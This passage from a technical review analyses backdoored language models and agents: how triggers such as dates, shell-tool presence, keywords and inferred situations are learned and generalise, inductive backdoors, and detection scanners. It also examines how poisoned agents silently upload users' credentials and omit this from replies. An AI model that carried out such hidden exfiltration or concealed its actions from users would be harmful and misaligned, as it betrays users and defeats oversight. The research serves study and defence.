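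The same study extends the attack to a model that reads images of the shop, but the success rate reported for the last step is inconsistent, at 100% in the summary and 75% in the detailed breakdown. If each rate in the breakdown counts only the runs in which the previous steps succeeded, the agent would complete the whole chain about 74% of the time.

The researchers also claim that the backdoor makes agents better at ordinary shopping tasks, but it helped only some of the models. AgentLM-7B completed 38% of these tasks before fine-tuning, 56% after fine-tuning on clean examples, and 68% after fine-tuning on clean and poisoned ones. This is probably because the examples with missing cues taught it to turn back from unexpected pages. Qwen3-8B completed 18% of tasks after clean fine-tuning and only 10% with the backdoor, and Llama-3.1-8B also did better with clean data. The two models that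 benefited had already been trained on the same shop.

Some histories extend beyond a single conversation. Imu and colleagues use a running count of trigger words to move a model through four stages:

| Stage | Reasoning | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Leaves out a necessary step | Correct |
| 3 | Contains an invalid step | Correct |
| 4 | Contains an invalid step | Wrong |

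The model's only cue is a hidden token from the separate program that keeps the count. The training data is close to a matched design. Every problem appears at all four stages, and the researchers spread the visible trigger words evenly, so only the hidden token predicts how good the reasoning should be. They report the gradual decline in several model families and on several sets of reasoning problems, but these tests did not involve agents using tools.

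Counting trigger words makes failures hard to reproduce. Suppose the fourth stage starts at the tenth trigger word, and the request containing that word gets a wrong answer. An investigator who copies the request into a fresh installation will start from a count of one and get a correct answer with sound reasoning. Even on the original installation, a request without trigger words will get a normal answer. To reproduce the failure, the investigator would need the whole history or access to the program that keeps the count.

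### Situations the model has to infer

The closest thing to an inferred situation is the trigger that Haryati and Zychlinski built into Qwen3-8B in 2026. If the model detects on the first turn of a conversation that it has a shell tool (one that runs commands on a computer), it sends a secret from that computer to the attacker and then answers the user's request. Connecting the model to a suitable harness is enough to activate the backdoor, without a signal from the attacker or any particular wording from the user.

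The researchers varied the training prompts to stop the model from relying on fixed wording. Some prompts listed the available tools, some described them in other words, some only gave the assistant a personality, and some conversations had no system prompt. The payload appeared in all five tool-calling formats used in training, and did not appear when the model had no shell tool. It also appeared in all 20 trials in which the system prompt prohibited it. Twenty successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, and the trials covered four prompts in five formats, with only one trial per combination.

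How much the model had to infer depends on the harness. Many harnesses send a structured list of tools, and a short program could search that list for a shell tool, which runs commands. When the harness describes its tools in ordinary prose, the model has to interpret the description. Either way, recognising a shell tool is much easier than recognising, for example, that the agent is working on a hospital's live system rather than a test copy.

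The untriggered cases can't fully match the triggered ones, because an agent without a shell tool can't do the same work. A plain chat is a particularly weak control because it removes every other tool, and the instructions for using them, along with the shell. If the model doesn't try to send the secret in a plain chat, the trigger could be either the shell specifically or the presence of any tool. A better comparison would replace the shell with another tool, such as a calendar, keep the user's first message the same, and check whether the model still tries to send the secret.

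A trigger can also be spread across the input. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by the security company AISLE, describes a backdoor that depends on which software project a file comes from. It argues that such triggers are harder to train because the model has to combine many small clues and may learn the wrong one. This is plausible because files from one project often share a copyright notice, a folder structure and a style of naming. A model that had learned to spot only the copyright notice would pass most tests of whether it recognised the project. A researcher could check for this by removing the notice from the project's files and adding it to files from other projects.

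### Why situations are harder to control than dates

Changing the date in a system prompt usually doesn't change what the agent has to do, but changing the agent's situation often does. For example, an agent with permission to edit a file might make the edit and run ten tests, while an agent without permission might stop and ask the user for help. If the payload appears more often when the agent has permission, the permission may be the trigger, or the agent may have had more opportunities to produce the payload.

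The number of opportunities alone can produce a large difference. If an agent has probability *q* of carrying out the payload at each step, whatever the situation, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

When the chance of the behaviour at each step, *q*, is 0.1%, the chance that it occurs at least once is 0.2% over two steps and 2% over twenty. A researcher who compared runs of these lengths would see a tenfold difference even though the behaviour had no trigger.

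The best remedy is to change the situation as little as possible. A researcher can record an agent's work up to a certain tool result, make two copies that differ only in that result, and let the agent continue from each. This works well for the name of a machine, because the agent's task is the same whether the output shows "test-07" or "prod-07". It works less well for the presence of an error message, because the error also gives the agent a problem to solve. It is fairer to compare two different errors that need the same repair. Even then, the agent may run another command whose output contradicts the edited result.

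Cues also tend to occur together. A live server is likely to have a recognisable name, stricter permissions, real customer records and longer logs than a test machine. A backdoor that activates on live servers might depend on any of these, and recordings of ordinary work would contain few cases where one appears without the others. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier that could predict the trigger from what came before it, which shows that this problem occurs in practice.

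A backdoor meant to require two cues may activate on only one, even when the training data separates them. Wen and colleagues built a backdoor that was supposed to require both the string "cf" at the start of the input and a minimum length. Their training data included 300 examples with the string but not the length, and 300 with the length but not the string, all with normal answers. The backdoor still began to activate on short inputs that contained "cf", because the string was easier to learn and the model partly relied on it instead of the length. Adding more examples just below the minimum length largely fixed this.

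Finally, the number of situations grows multiplicatively. Suppose an agent's situation has five cues (the machine's name, the user's location, the agent's permissions, the latest tool result and the stage of the task), and each can take four values. The number of different situations is

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 4^5 = 1{,}024.$$

A sixth cue with four values would raise the number of situations from 1,024 to 4,096. Even with 1,024, running 1,000 tests in each would take just over a million runs. That many tests would be enough to put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the false trigger rate in each situation. A comparable test of a date trigger needs only 2,000 runs, 1,000 with the trigger date and 1,000 without. Testing a random selection of situations isn't a good substitute, because if the backdoor activates in only one of the 1,024, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance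 of including it.

A trigger that depends on only some of the cues is easier to test for. With five cues, a tester needs only 16 situations to include every combination of values for each pair of cues.

| Number of cues the trigger depends on | Situations needed to include every possible trigger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 |
| 4 | 256 |
| 5 | 1,024 |

Each situation needs several runs, because the payload may not appear every time. If it appears in 78% of triggered runs, as in the longest conversations that Wen and colleagues tested, a single run would miss it 22% of the time, but three runs would all miss it about 1% of the time. With three runs per situation, testing every pair of cues would take 48 runs for each task, which is practical. Testing sequences would take more runs, because three observations can occur in six orders.

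This method covers only cues that the tester has thought to vary. The five cues in the example don't include conversation length, so a tester could test all 1,024 situations in short conversations and never activate a backdoor that depends on length.

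## What condition the model has learned

A high attack success rate shows that a model responds to the triggers in the test, but not which rule it follows. To find the rule, a researcher needs to test the model on near misses, which are inputs that share some features of the trigger and lack others.

Suppose an agent uploads files in every test where its machine is named "prod-07" and in none where the name is "test-07". It may have learned that exact name, any name that begins with "prod", or any name that suggests a live system. If it learned the exact name, it would not upload files on a machine named "prod-08", but under either of the other two rules it would. It would upload files on a machine named "live-07" only if it learned the third rule.

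### Which part of the trigger matters

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* trained a small Qwen model to label prompts as harmless or as prompt injections. Fifty poisoned examples taught the model to label an injection harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.) The paper then tested the model on injections with other phrases in front of them.

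| Opening phrase | Injections labelled harmless |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 100% |
| Another RFC, with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| Another technical authority, with a section number | 17% |
| Another technical authority, without one | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |

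The rate was 0% for every kind of phrase when the training data contained no poisoned examples. In the backdoored model, leaving out the section number lowered the rate by six percentage points, while replacing the RFC with another authority lowered it by 79 points. The model had mostly learned to respond to "RFC" and a number. Ordinary untriggered tests would rarely reveal this rule because few prompts cite an RFC.

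Llama 3.2, with one billion weights, learned a different rule from the same trigger. It labelled 90% of injections harmless when the opening phrase began with a lower-case "per", even if the rest of the phrase was meaningless, and 5% otherwise. Qwen learned a narrower rule when trained on a longer trigger about an admin token. The rule still applied when the verb or ending changed, but it depended on capitalization and didn't extend to any other category of phrase.

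The amount of poisoned data also affected the condition the model learned. With 20 poisoned examples, Qwen responded to the exact trigger 53% of the time and to other RFC citations with section numbers 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%, so the backdoor became less specific as it became more reliable. These results come from small classifiers in a single-author study, and an agent might behave differently.

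### When part of the trigger is enough

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) found that a fragment of a trigger can often activate a backdoor. The researchers trained models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the input contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, a trigger five tokens long. For each length from zero to five tokens, they added 100 random selections of the trigger's tokens to prompts the models hadn't seen. The zero-token selections show how often the hostile sentence appears with no trigger.

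Gemma-3-270m, a very small model, produced the payload about half the time when the input contained only one of the trigger's five tokens. Llama-3.1-8B often did so with three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

A vertical bar alone was enough to activate Gemma's backdoor. If each bar is a separate token, a token chosen at random from the trigger will be a bar 40% of the time, which would explain most of the 50% activation rate. A model that reacts to bars would also react to many tables and code snippets. Other models in the study generalised differently, responding to strings similar in meaning to the trigger.

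The researchers also trained models to write insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year. For one of these models, their scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Li, Han and colleagues (July 2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, built backdoors that made two chat models answer harmful requests. They cut each of three triggers, including "Current year: 2024", into ten shorter strings and tried each string on 50 requests. The table shows some results for the year trigger.

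| Text added to the request | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 58% |
| "Current year:" | 58% | 60% |
| "year: 2024" | 60% | 42% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |
| "Current" | 32% | 30% |
| "Cur" | 30% | 22% |

When the prompt kept the words "Current year:" but left out 2024, Llama answered four fewer requests out of 50 and Qwen answered one more, so the number seems to have contributed little. A model that had learned to respond to those words alone would probably also activate if the year given were 2019. The models in *SilentCall* couldn't have relied on this shortcut, because their clean examples stated a year too.

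The paper's conclusion that the trigger's form and position make little difference is too strong. Llama's rate for the trigger "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% to 18% when the phrase moved from the start of the request to the end. For a third trigger, "BadMagic", Qwen answered 50% of requests containing the full word but only 6% of those containing just "gic".

The comparison of fragments also has no column for the same requests with nothing added. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general, so Llama might have answered some of the 30% that it answered with "Cur" anyway. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives a measure that corrects for this. Let *U* be how often the unwanted behaviour appears, *P* the prompt under test and *N* a neutral prompt. The strength of the backdoor is then

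$$\big[U_{\text{trained}}(P)-U_{\text{trained}}(N)\big]-\big[U_{\text{original}}(P)-U_{\text{original}}(N)\big].$$

Suppose the trained model answered 30% of harmful requests with "Cur" and 25% with a neutral prompt, while the original model answered 2% with either. The fragment's strength would be only five percentage points.

*Inoculation Adapters* is about unintended backdoors. Some developers train a model on bad behaviour under a system prompt that asks for it, such as one describing an evil assistant, hoping that the behaviour won't appear without the prompt. In some of the paper's experiments, the behaviour also appeared under prompts that only resembled the original in structure or shared a keyword with it.

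A model can learn a narrow trigger. In *OPBackdoor* (2026), hostile language in the prompt helped activate the backdoor. Replacing the hostility with frustration or pressure, without insults, largely prevented activation. The paper found that contrasting training examples were critical to making the backdoor this selective.

A model's earlier training can also affect how broadly it generalises a learned behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one task with no system prompt can make it generalise more broadly from later training under a different prompt. The same poisoned data might therefore produce a broader trigger in one copy of a model than in another whose earlier fine-tuning was different.

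### What happens inside the GAPERON models

Researchers can infer the rule a model has learned by testing inputs that almost match the trigger. They can also look inside the model to see how the trigger leads to the payload. GAPERON, a family of English–French language models, is well suited to this because its backdoors are harmless. Its developers added two triggers during pretraining, each a phrase of three Latin words. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other in German.

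Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested altered versions of the three-word French trigger in the model with eight billion weights. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, about 96% of the time in four of the five other word orders, and 70% of the time when completely reversed. Shuffling the tokens within and between the words reduced the share of prompts on which the model favoured French from 98% to 12%. The model has therefore learned a condition closer to "these three words, in almost any order" than to a fixed phrase.

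*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the backdoor uses parts of the model that normally control the output language. It studies attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights.

The researchers first looked for the heads that carry information about the trigger. They took 1,000 English passages and made ten fake Latin triggers for each language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They ran the model on a passage with a fake trigger, but replaced the output of one head with its average output on passages with the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, that head carried information about the trigger. Without the fake triggers, the method would also pick out heads that react to any Latin.

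They then looked for the heads that encode the language of ordinary text. This time they compared passages in French with the same passages in English, without a trigger. For each comparison, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect.

The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap. It is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

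The index is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. If two sets of ten heads share *s* heads, they contain 20 − *s* different heads altogether, so the index is *s*/(20 − *s*).

| Heads shared, out of ten | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.43 |

Across the three models and two languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the trigger heads and the language heads had between three and six in common. In the 8-billion-weight model, they shared five for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average. The probability of sharing five by chance is less than one in a million, according to the paper.

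The overlap suggests that the backdoor uses the model's existing ability to write French or German. That makes sense, because a model that already writes French only has to learn when to do it. But the overlap mostly concerns how the model produces the payload, and is only weak evidence about which phrases count as the trigger. Testing fake triggers that differ from the real one by a single word would give better evidence.

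The evidence is also weaker for French than for German. Removing the shared heads made the model much worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is close to a default for these models because their training data contains so much of it.

Kulumba and colleagues found that, in the model's middle layers, a classifier trained to recognise French labelled the triggered text as English, even though the trigger's signal was present and necessary at every layer. The classifier recognised the signal as French again only at the end. The signal therefore seems to follow a separate path through the model before joining the usual path to French.

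A third study, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), broke the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each responding to a particular pattern. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features did control it. Detecting a trigger and acting on it are therefore at least partly separate inside these models, much as the formula *d* × *c* assumes.

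Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts of a model. If they do, a trigger could work by activating something the model learned before anyone poisoned it.

### Backdoors that appear nowhere in the training data

Poisoned data usually contains both the trigger and the payload. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described inductive backdoors, where the data contains neither and the model learns both by generalising from other examples.

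Their best-known experiment uses the *Terminator* films. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a killer robot in the first film, set in 1984, and a protective one in the sequels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the benevolent goals of the robot in the sequels. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the robot in the first film.

The main control is that the fine-tuning data never mentions 1984 as a trigger or gives an example of the malevolent goals. The model can't have memorised a link between them during fine-tuning, so it must have used what it already knew about the films. The researchers' summary of the experiment doesn't include how often the reversal occurred, so its frequency can't be compared with the 99.6% success rates for date triggers in agents.

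The second experiment tested whether a model could complete a series of triggers. Each trigger was a string of digits with a number in a fixed position, and the payload was to act like the US president with that number. For example, "57201609" has 16 as its fifth and sixth digits, so it stands for Abraham Lincoln, the sixteenth president. The other digits are random. A model that used the third and fourth digits instead would act like James Garfield, the twentieth president.

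The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and used their numbers in the test. A model that had memorised the training strings could not tell which president matched a new number. To succeed, a model has to learn which digits matter and connect them with the order of the presidents, which it knows from pretraining.

Training succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents rose quickly from chance to 100% during the second pass through the training data. The training loss showed no matching change, so monitoring it would not have revealed that the model had learned the rule. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that training runs for their date backdoor with nearly the same loss had very different attack success rates.

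The results for the held-out presidents are stronger evidence of a general rule than the *Terminator* result, because each president is a separate test with a known right answer. The *Terminator* result is more surprising, but it is a single reversal.

### Why a model might prefer one rule to another

Betley and colleagues offer an explanation based on another of their experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that gave nineteenth-century names for bird species. The model then behaved on unrelated subjects as if it were in the nineteenth century. It answered 38 when asked how many states the US has.

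Two rules fit the training data. Under *H*₁, the model behaves as if it were in the nineteenth century all the time. Under *H*₂, it does so only when asked about birds. If *D* is the training data, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

Both rules predict the bird names equally well, so the first fraction on the right is about 1. The result then depends on the second fraction, the ratio of the two rules' plausibility before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 had read many texts by people from the nineteenth century but none by people who wrote as if they lived in that century only when discussing birds, which would make the broader rule easier to learn.

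The same reasoning applies to any two triggers that fit the poisoned data equally well. In the *Terminator* experiment, one rule is to have benevolent goals in every year. Another is to act as the Terminator, whose goals depend on which film the date belongs to. The second rule is more complicated, but a model trained on a lot of text about the films may still learn it easily.

The weakness of this explanation is that it was proposed after the result was known. If the model had stayed benevolent in 1984, someone could have explained that by saying that helpful assistants are far more common in its training data than killer robots. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general theory for predicting which generalisations will occur.

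### When a year is more than a string

These experiments make date triggers and content triggers harder to separate. The prompts in *SilentCall* and the *Terminator* experiment both state a year, but in the *Terminator* experiment the year matters because of a story the model associates with it. Conversely, the old-fashioned bird names made the model act as if the date had changed. A tester who changes only the date may therefore also change what the model associates with the prompt.

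How far this applies to other years is uncertain. Few characters are as famous as the Terminator, and even fewer have opposite goals in different years. The year 1984 is also the title of George Orwell's novel about a totalitarian state, and that association could make a model more sinister for reasons unrelated to the film. Testing 1983 and 1985 would help rule this out, as would comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained on benevolent goals that don't involve the Terminator.

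An association can probably only bring out behaviour that the model already connects with the cue. It could make a model hostile when the cue is the year 1984, but it couldn't supply the invented server address in *SilentCall*. The inductive experiments measured what a model said or whom it imitated, so they are weaker evidence about an agent's tool calls.

These results have been only partly replicated. Betley and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effects aren't peculiar to GPT-4.1. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) independently replicated a related experiment on food. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The bias spread beyond food. When a prompt dated 2027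 asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Israel's Mossad. The paper doesn't say how often such answers occurred.

The researchers then looked for features that controlled the bias and found only two that did so consistently. Both responded to Hebrew text and content related to Israel. Five features found in several other kinds of backdoor had little effect here. This supports the idea that the behaviour works through a concept the model already has.

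The replication's training data included 2027, so the model had to generalise only the behaviour, not the trigger. This makes the backdoor only half inductive under Betley and colleagues' definition. 2027 is also not associated with a famous story, so the model could have learned it as an arbitrary label, as it may have learned 2026 in *SilentCall*. The replication is therefore good evidence that a narrowly trained behaviour can generalise, but weak evidence that a year can act as a trigger through its associations.

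The *Terminator* experiment could test that directly by separating the date from the string, as the four-cell design separates a user's purpose from a keyword. One prompt could say that the Los Angeles Olympics are on and Ronald Reagan is running for a second term, which identifies 1984 without naming it. Another could say that the year is 2004 and the user is reading Orwell's *1984*. A model that responds to the date should turn malevolent only on the first prompt, and a model that responds to the string should do so only on the second.

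## Whether concealment depends on the trigger

A backdoor can do more damage if the user never notices it. The agents in *SilentCall* upload the user's credentials and then reply as if they had done only what the user asked. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how reliably the agents do this, but only with a date as the trigger. Agents triggered by a keyword, a location or a user's purpose might hide their actions equally reliably or less reliably.

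### Three meanings of deception

Papers on backdoors use the word "deception" for several different things. Suppose a user asks an agent to install some packages, and the agent installs them but also uploads the user's passwords. It could then deceive the user in three ways:

- Omission: the agent replies "I've installed the packages", which is true but leaves out the upload.
- False statement: the agent replies "I ran one command, and nothing left your computer."
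- Planning to avoid notice: the agent's reasoning includes a thought such as "The user would object to the upload, so I won't mention it."

Evidence of omission isn't evidence of planning, because omission can be a trained reflex.

Both papers by Pallakonda and colleagues measured omission but not false statements, because a reply that denied the upload would get the same score as one that left it out. Neither paper reports asking the agent afterwards to list the commands it had run, which would be an easy way to distinguish omission from denial.

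The evidence on planning is weaker still. During the reinforcement learning in *Sleeper Cell*, an attempt scored zero if words such as "exfil", "malicious" or "attacker" appeared in the reply or in the model's thinking. The paper claims that its agents conceal their actions in their reasoning, but it gives no separate result for the thinking text. Such a result would be hard to interpret anyway, because the training penalised particular words, and a model could avoid those three by writing "Upload the environment variables as usual". *SilentCall* doesn't say whether its count of mentions covers the thinking text, although it recommends also checking the reasoning in future tests.

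The published results on concealment therefore cover the agents' replies but not their visible reasoning.

### How often the agents mentioned the upload

In *SilentCall*, none of the six poisoned models mentioned the upload in any reply to a triggered request at temperature zero. Each model received 1,000 such requests, so its true disclosure rate for requests of this kind is probably below 0.3%. At higher temperatures, every model's average rate stayed below 0.4%.

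The original model, which Pallakonda and colleagues used as a baseline, mentioned the same upload in over 90% of replies, so brevity alone can't explain why the poisoned models didn't mention it.

The measurement could undercount disclosures. The researchers searched each reply for a string that identifies the payload, then checked the matches by hand. The check removes false alarms, but it can't find disclosures that the search missed. A reply such as "I also backed up your environment settings" might not contain the string, and would count as silence. Reading a random sample of the unmatched replies would show whether this happens. If a sample of 300 contained no disclosures, the rate among all unmatched replies would probably be below 1%.

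The user may also see the list of tool calls, so *SilentCall* measured how often the upload came with the call that the user's request needed. At temperature zero, 95–97% of uploads did. The rest appeared without the correct call, which would be easier to notice. The share with the correct call fell as temperature rose, to about 87% for one of the larger models at a temperature of 2.0.

### Where the silence comes from

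*SilentCall* attributes the silence to how the researchers made the poisoned examples. They changed the year and inserted the upload with its result, but left the rest of each conversation as it was, so the assistant's next message was still the one written for a conversation with no upload. A model trained on thousands of these examples learns to follow an upload with a reply that doesn't mention it. The first stage of training doesn't specifically reward silence.

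Six months earlier, the same researchers had given a different explanation. *Sleeper Cell* says that models with only the first stage of training often state what they have done, and it presents reinforcement learning as the way to stop them. Its own results don't support this:

| | After the first stage | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that revealed the upload, temperature zero | 0% | 0% |
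| Replies that revealed the upload, average over 21 temperatures | 0.23% | 0.16% |

At about 89 replies per temperature, the averages correspond to about four and three replies out of nearly 1,900. A difference of about one reply is no evidence of an improvement, although Pallakonda and colleagues call it "statistically superior stealth". Some of these replies may not have been disclosures, since most came from requests for logs, where the model included an "export" variable in a command it suggested to the user.

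The September paper drops the earlier claim and says that ordinary fine-tuning alone produces the silence. Its reinforcement learning did reward silence, giving an upload half as much credit if the reply mentioned it. But this kind of training compares a model's attempts with one another, so if every attempt is already silent, the reward for silence can't raise one attempt's score above another's.

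The copied replies are a plausible explanation, but the experiment lacks the control that would best test it. The paper gives no disclosure rate for the model trained only on benign examples, because that model never produces the upload. The researchers could have put the upload in that model's context, as they did for the original model. If the benign-only model also failed to mention the upload, learning to write short replies about the requested task might be enough to cause the omission, without poisoned examples. If it mentioned the upload 90% of the time, the copied replies would be the likely cause.

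### Why silence might carry over to other triggers

This explanation doesn't depend on the trigger being a date. The trigger affects whether the agent makes the upload, but the upload is already in the agent's context when it writes its reply, so the reply depends on what the model has learned to write after an upload. If a researcher used a city instead of a year as the trigger and kept everything else the same, the poisoned examples would contain the same uploads followed by the same replies.

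This argument treats activation and disclosure as separate steps. If *A* is the payload and *M* is a mention of it in the reply, the chance that a triggered request leads to a hidden payload is

$$P(A \text{ and not } M) = P(A) \times \left[1 - P(M \mid A)\right].$$

Changing the trigger may change *P*(*A*), the attack success rate. If the argument is right, it won't change *P*(*M* | *A*), the share of payloads that the agent mentions. An unreliable intent trigger could produce fewer uploads than a date trigger, but the agent would hide the same share of them.

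A researcher could test part of this prediction on the existing *SilentCall* models by putting the upload in the context of a conversation dated 2025, so that the trigger is absent, and counting how often the model mentions it. If the model stays silent, it has learned not to report that upload whatever the date. If it mentions the upload in conversations dated 2025 but not in those dated 2026, its silence depends on the trigger. The second result is possible because the model never saw an upload with an earlier date during training.

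Comparisons of disclosure between triggers should count only the replies that follow a payload. *SilentCall* instead reports the share of all triggered replies that mention the payload, which equals *P*(*A*) × *P*(*M* | *A*). Its attack success rate is above 99%, so this is almost the same as *P*(*M* | *A*), but the measure could be misleading for a less reliable trigger. If the payload appeared on 40% of triggered requests and the agent mentioned it in a quarter of those cases, the reported rate would be only 10%.

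### How a trigger could affect concealment

The argument assumes that the trigger has no further influence once the agent has made the call. This assumption is reasonable for a date in a system prompt, which users rarely see and has little to do with most requests. It is less safe for triggers in what the user writes or in the agent's situation.

A content trigger can make the payload relevant to the user's question. Suppose the backdoor activates on questions about network security, and a user asks, "Has anything on this machine sent data to an outside server today?" A reply copied from a clean conversation might be "No, I found no outgoing transfers." After the upload, that reply would be false, even though the training method is the same as for a date trigger. The model might instead mention the upload, because an accurate answer would include it.

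A user can also compare requests that contain a content trigger with requests that don't. With a date trigger, every request in a deployment that supplies the date is triggered once the trigger year starts, so a slightly longer wait or an extra line in the activity log may seem normal. A user who sees an extra tool call whenever they write in Arabic, but never when they write in English, has a better chance of spotting the pattern. The evidence is in the agent's tool calls rather than in anything it discloses, so a test that checks only the replies would miss it.

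An extra call is also easier to hide among other calls. All the requests in the *SilentCall* experiments needed a command, so the upload usually appeared alongside a legitimate call. A trigger keyword can appear in a question that needs no tools, such as "What does OBS stand for?" Any tool call would then look out of place, even if the reply didn't mention it.

A trigger that the model has to infer, such as a user's wish to cancel a subscription, might show up in its reasoning. The model might write "The user seems to want to leave" just before the payload, and a person reading the reasoning would see the condition. By contrast, a model can react to "2026" without writing anything about the year. Training the model not to write down the condition could also make it worse at recognising it, but none of these experiments measured this trade-off.

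The attack by Guo and colleagues is an extreme case because the trigger is part of the reasoning. With the plus-sign trigger, for example, the model may subtract instead of adding. The payload is a wrong step and usually a wrong answer, so the model has no separate action to leave out of its reply. Concealment means making the wrong step look plausible. The researchers tried to keep the altered reasoning close to normal reasoning. They also chose suggested opening questions that wouldn't activate the backdoor while users were paying the most attention. Neither technique shows whether an agent would hide a tool call.

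Finally, the context that triggers a backdoor may also affect whether the payload works. In the *SilentCall* training data, the upload always succeeds. If the backdoor activates on a company's production server, a firewall may block the upload, and an error message then appears in the agent's context. The copied replies contain no examples of what to write after a failed upload. The model might ignore the error, but it might also report it or ask the user for permission to try again.

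### What the studies of other triggers measured

Back-Reveal, the keyword attack in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, is the closest comparison. Each of its triggered training examples pairs the hidden action with a helpful answer to the user's question. The agent also disguises the action by sending the stolen details in a request that looks like a search of technical documentation and making a real search at the same time. The upload in *SilentCall* has no such disguise, so it would be easier for a person reading the tool calls to recognise.

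The paper says that the attack leaves "almost no signal" in the reply that the user sees, but its experiments don't measure how often the reply discloses the attack. The researchers identified activations from the tool calls alone, which don't show what the agent told the user, and they had no original-model baseline like the one in *SilentCall*. If the explanation in *SilentCall* is right, the helpful answers in the training data still make silence likely.

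Besides leaving something out, Back-Reveal's replies can steer the conversation towards personal details the attacker still wants, because the agent's answer uses text from the attacker's server. For example, an answer about a stuttering video stream might point out that performance depends on the user's region and internet provider, which could lead the user to name both. The statement is true, but its purpose is to help the attacker. The paper estimates how much information this could collect over several turns by assuming that users cooperate, and doesn't test whether real users would become suspicious.

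*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* trained its agents to announce the trigger instead of hiding the payload. The agents activate on a location, a network address, a language or a formal style, and they output a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before carrying out the payload. The phrase lets the researchers tell whether an agent has recognised the trigger even if it doesn't act on it. In the paper's example, the agent also states the harmful action it is about to take. The paper describes the phrase as part of the model's thinking, but the training examples write that thinking as ordinary text, so a user would probably see it.

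That study is therefore good evidence that the payload can depend on these triggers, but it isn't evidence that an agent would conceal the payload. It gives some indirect support to the explanation in *SilentCall*. With several kinds of trigger, the agents made the announcement almost every time they carried out the payload, so what they wrote about it followed their training examples. Agents trained on examples that don't mention the payload might likewise stay silent about it. But adding a fixed phrase before an action may be easier to learn than leaving out something the original model would normally report afterwards.

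The table compares the evidence from these agent studies. Intent is included because *Sleeper Cell* names it as a trigger for future work.

| Trigger | Conditional activation shown | False triggers measured | Concealment measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for omission from replies |
| Keywords in the request (*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*) | Yes | Yes, on general-purpose requests | No, although the training examples include a helpful answer as cover |
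| Language or formal style of the request (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*) | Yes | Yes | No, the agents learned to announce the trigger |
| Location or network address (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*) | Yes | Yes | No, the agents learned to announce the trigger |
| The user's intent | No | No | No |

Researchers could get the missing results in the last column by reusing the *SilentCall* conversations, replacing the year with a city in one version and with a keyword in another, and keeping the uploads and replies the same. If none of 300 replies that followed an upload mentioned it, the disclosure rate for that trigger would probably be below 1%. If a trigger worked only half the time, researchers would need about 600 triggered requests to get those 300 uploads.

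The city version should be tested first because it changes only one field in the system prompt. If the agent did not mention the upload when the trigger was a city but did when it was a keyword, the subject of the request would be a likely reason. The researchers could then ask every agent to list the commands it had run. An agent that had learned only to copy ordinary replies might list the upload, since those replies don't train it to lie when asked directly.

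## Detection and removal by type of trigger

Someone who downloads an agent usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, let alone what would trigger it. Some defences search for the trigger, so their success depends on the type of trigger. Others look instead for the payload or for changes in the model's weights. The user can also retrain the model in the hope of removing a backdoor that nobody has found.

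### Searching for a fixed string

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and it works in four steps:

1. The researchers give the model the opening of an empty conversation, up to the point where the user's message would start, and let it continue. They repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
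2. A program finds strings that recur across these outputs.
3. The scanner puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores its effect on the model.
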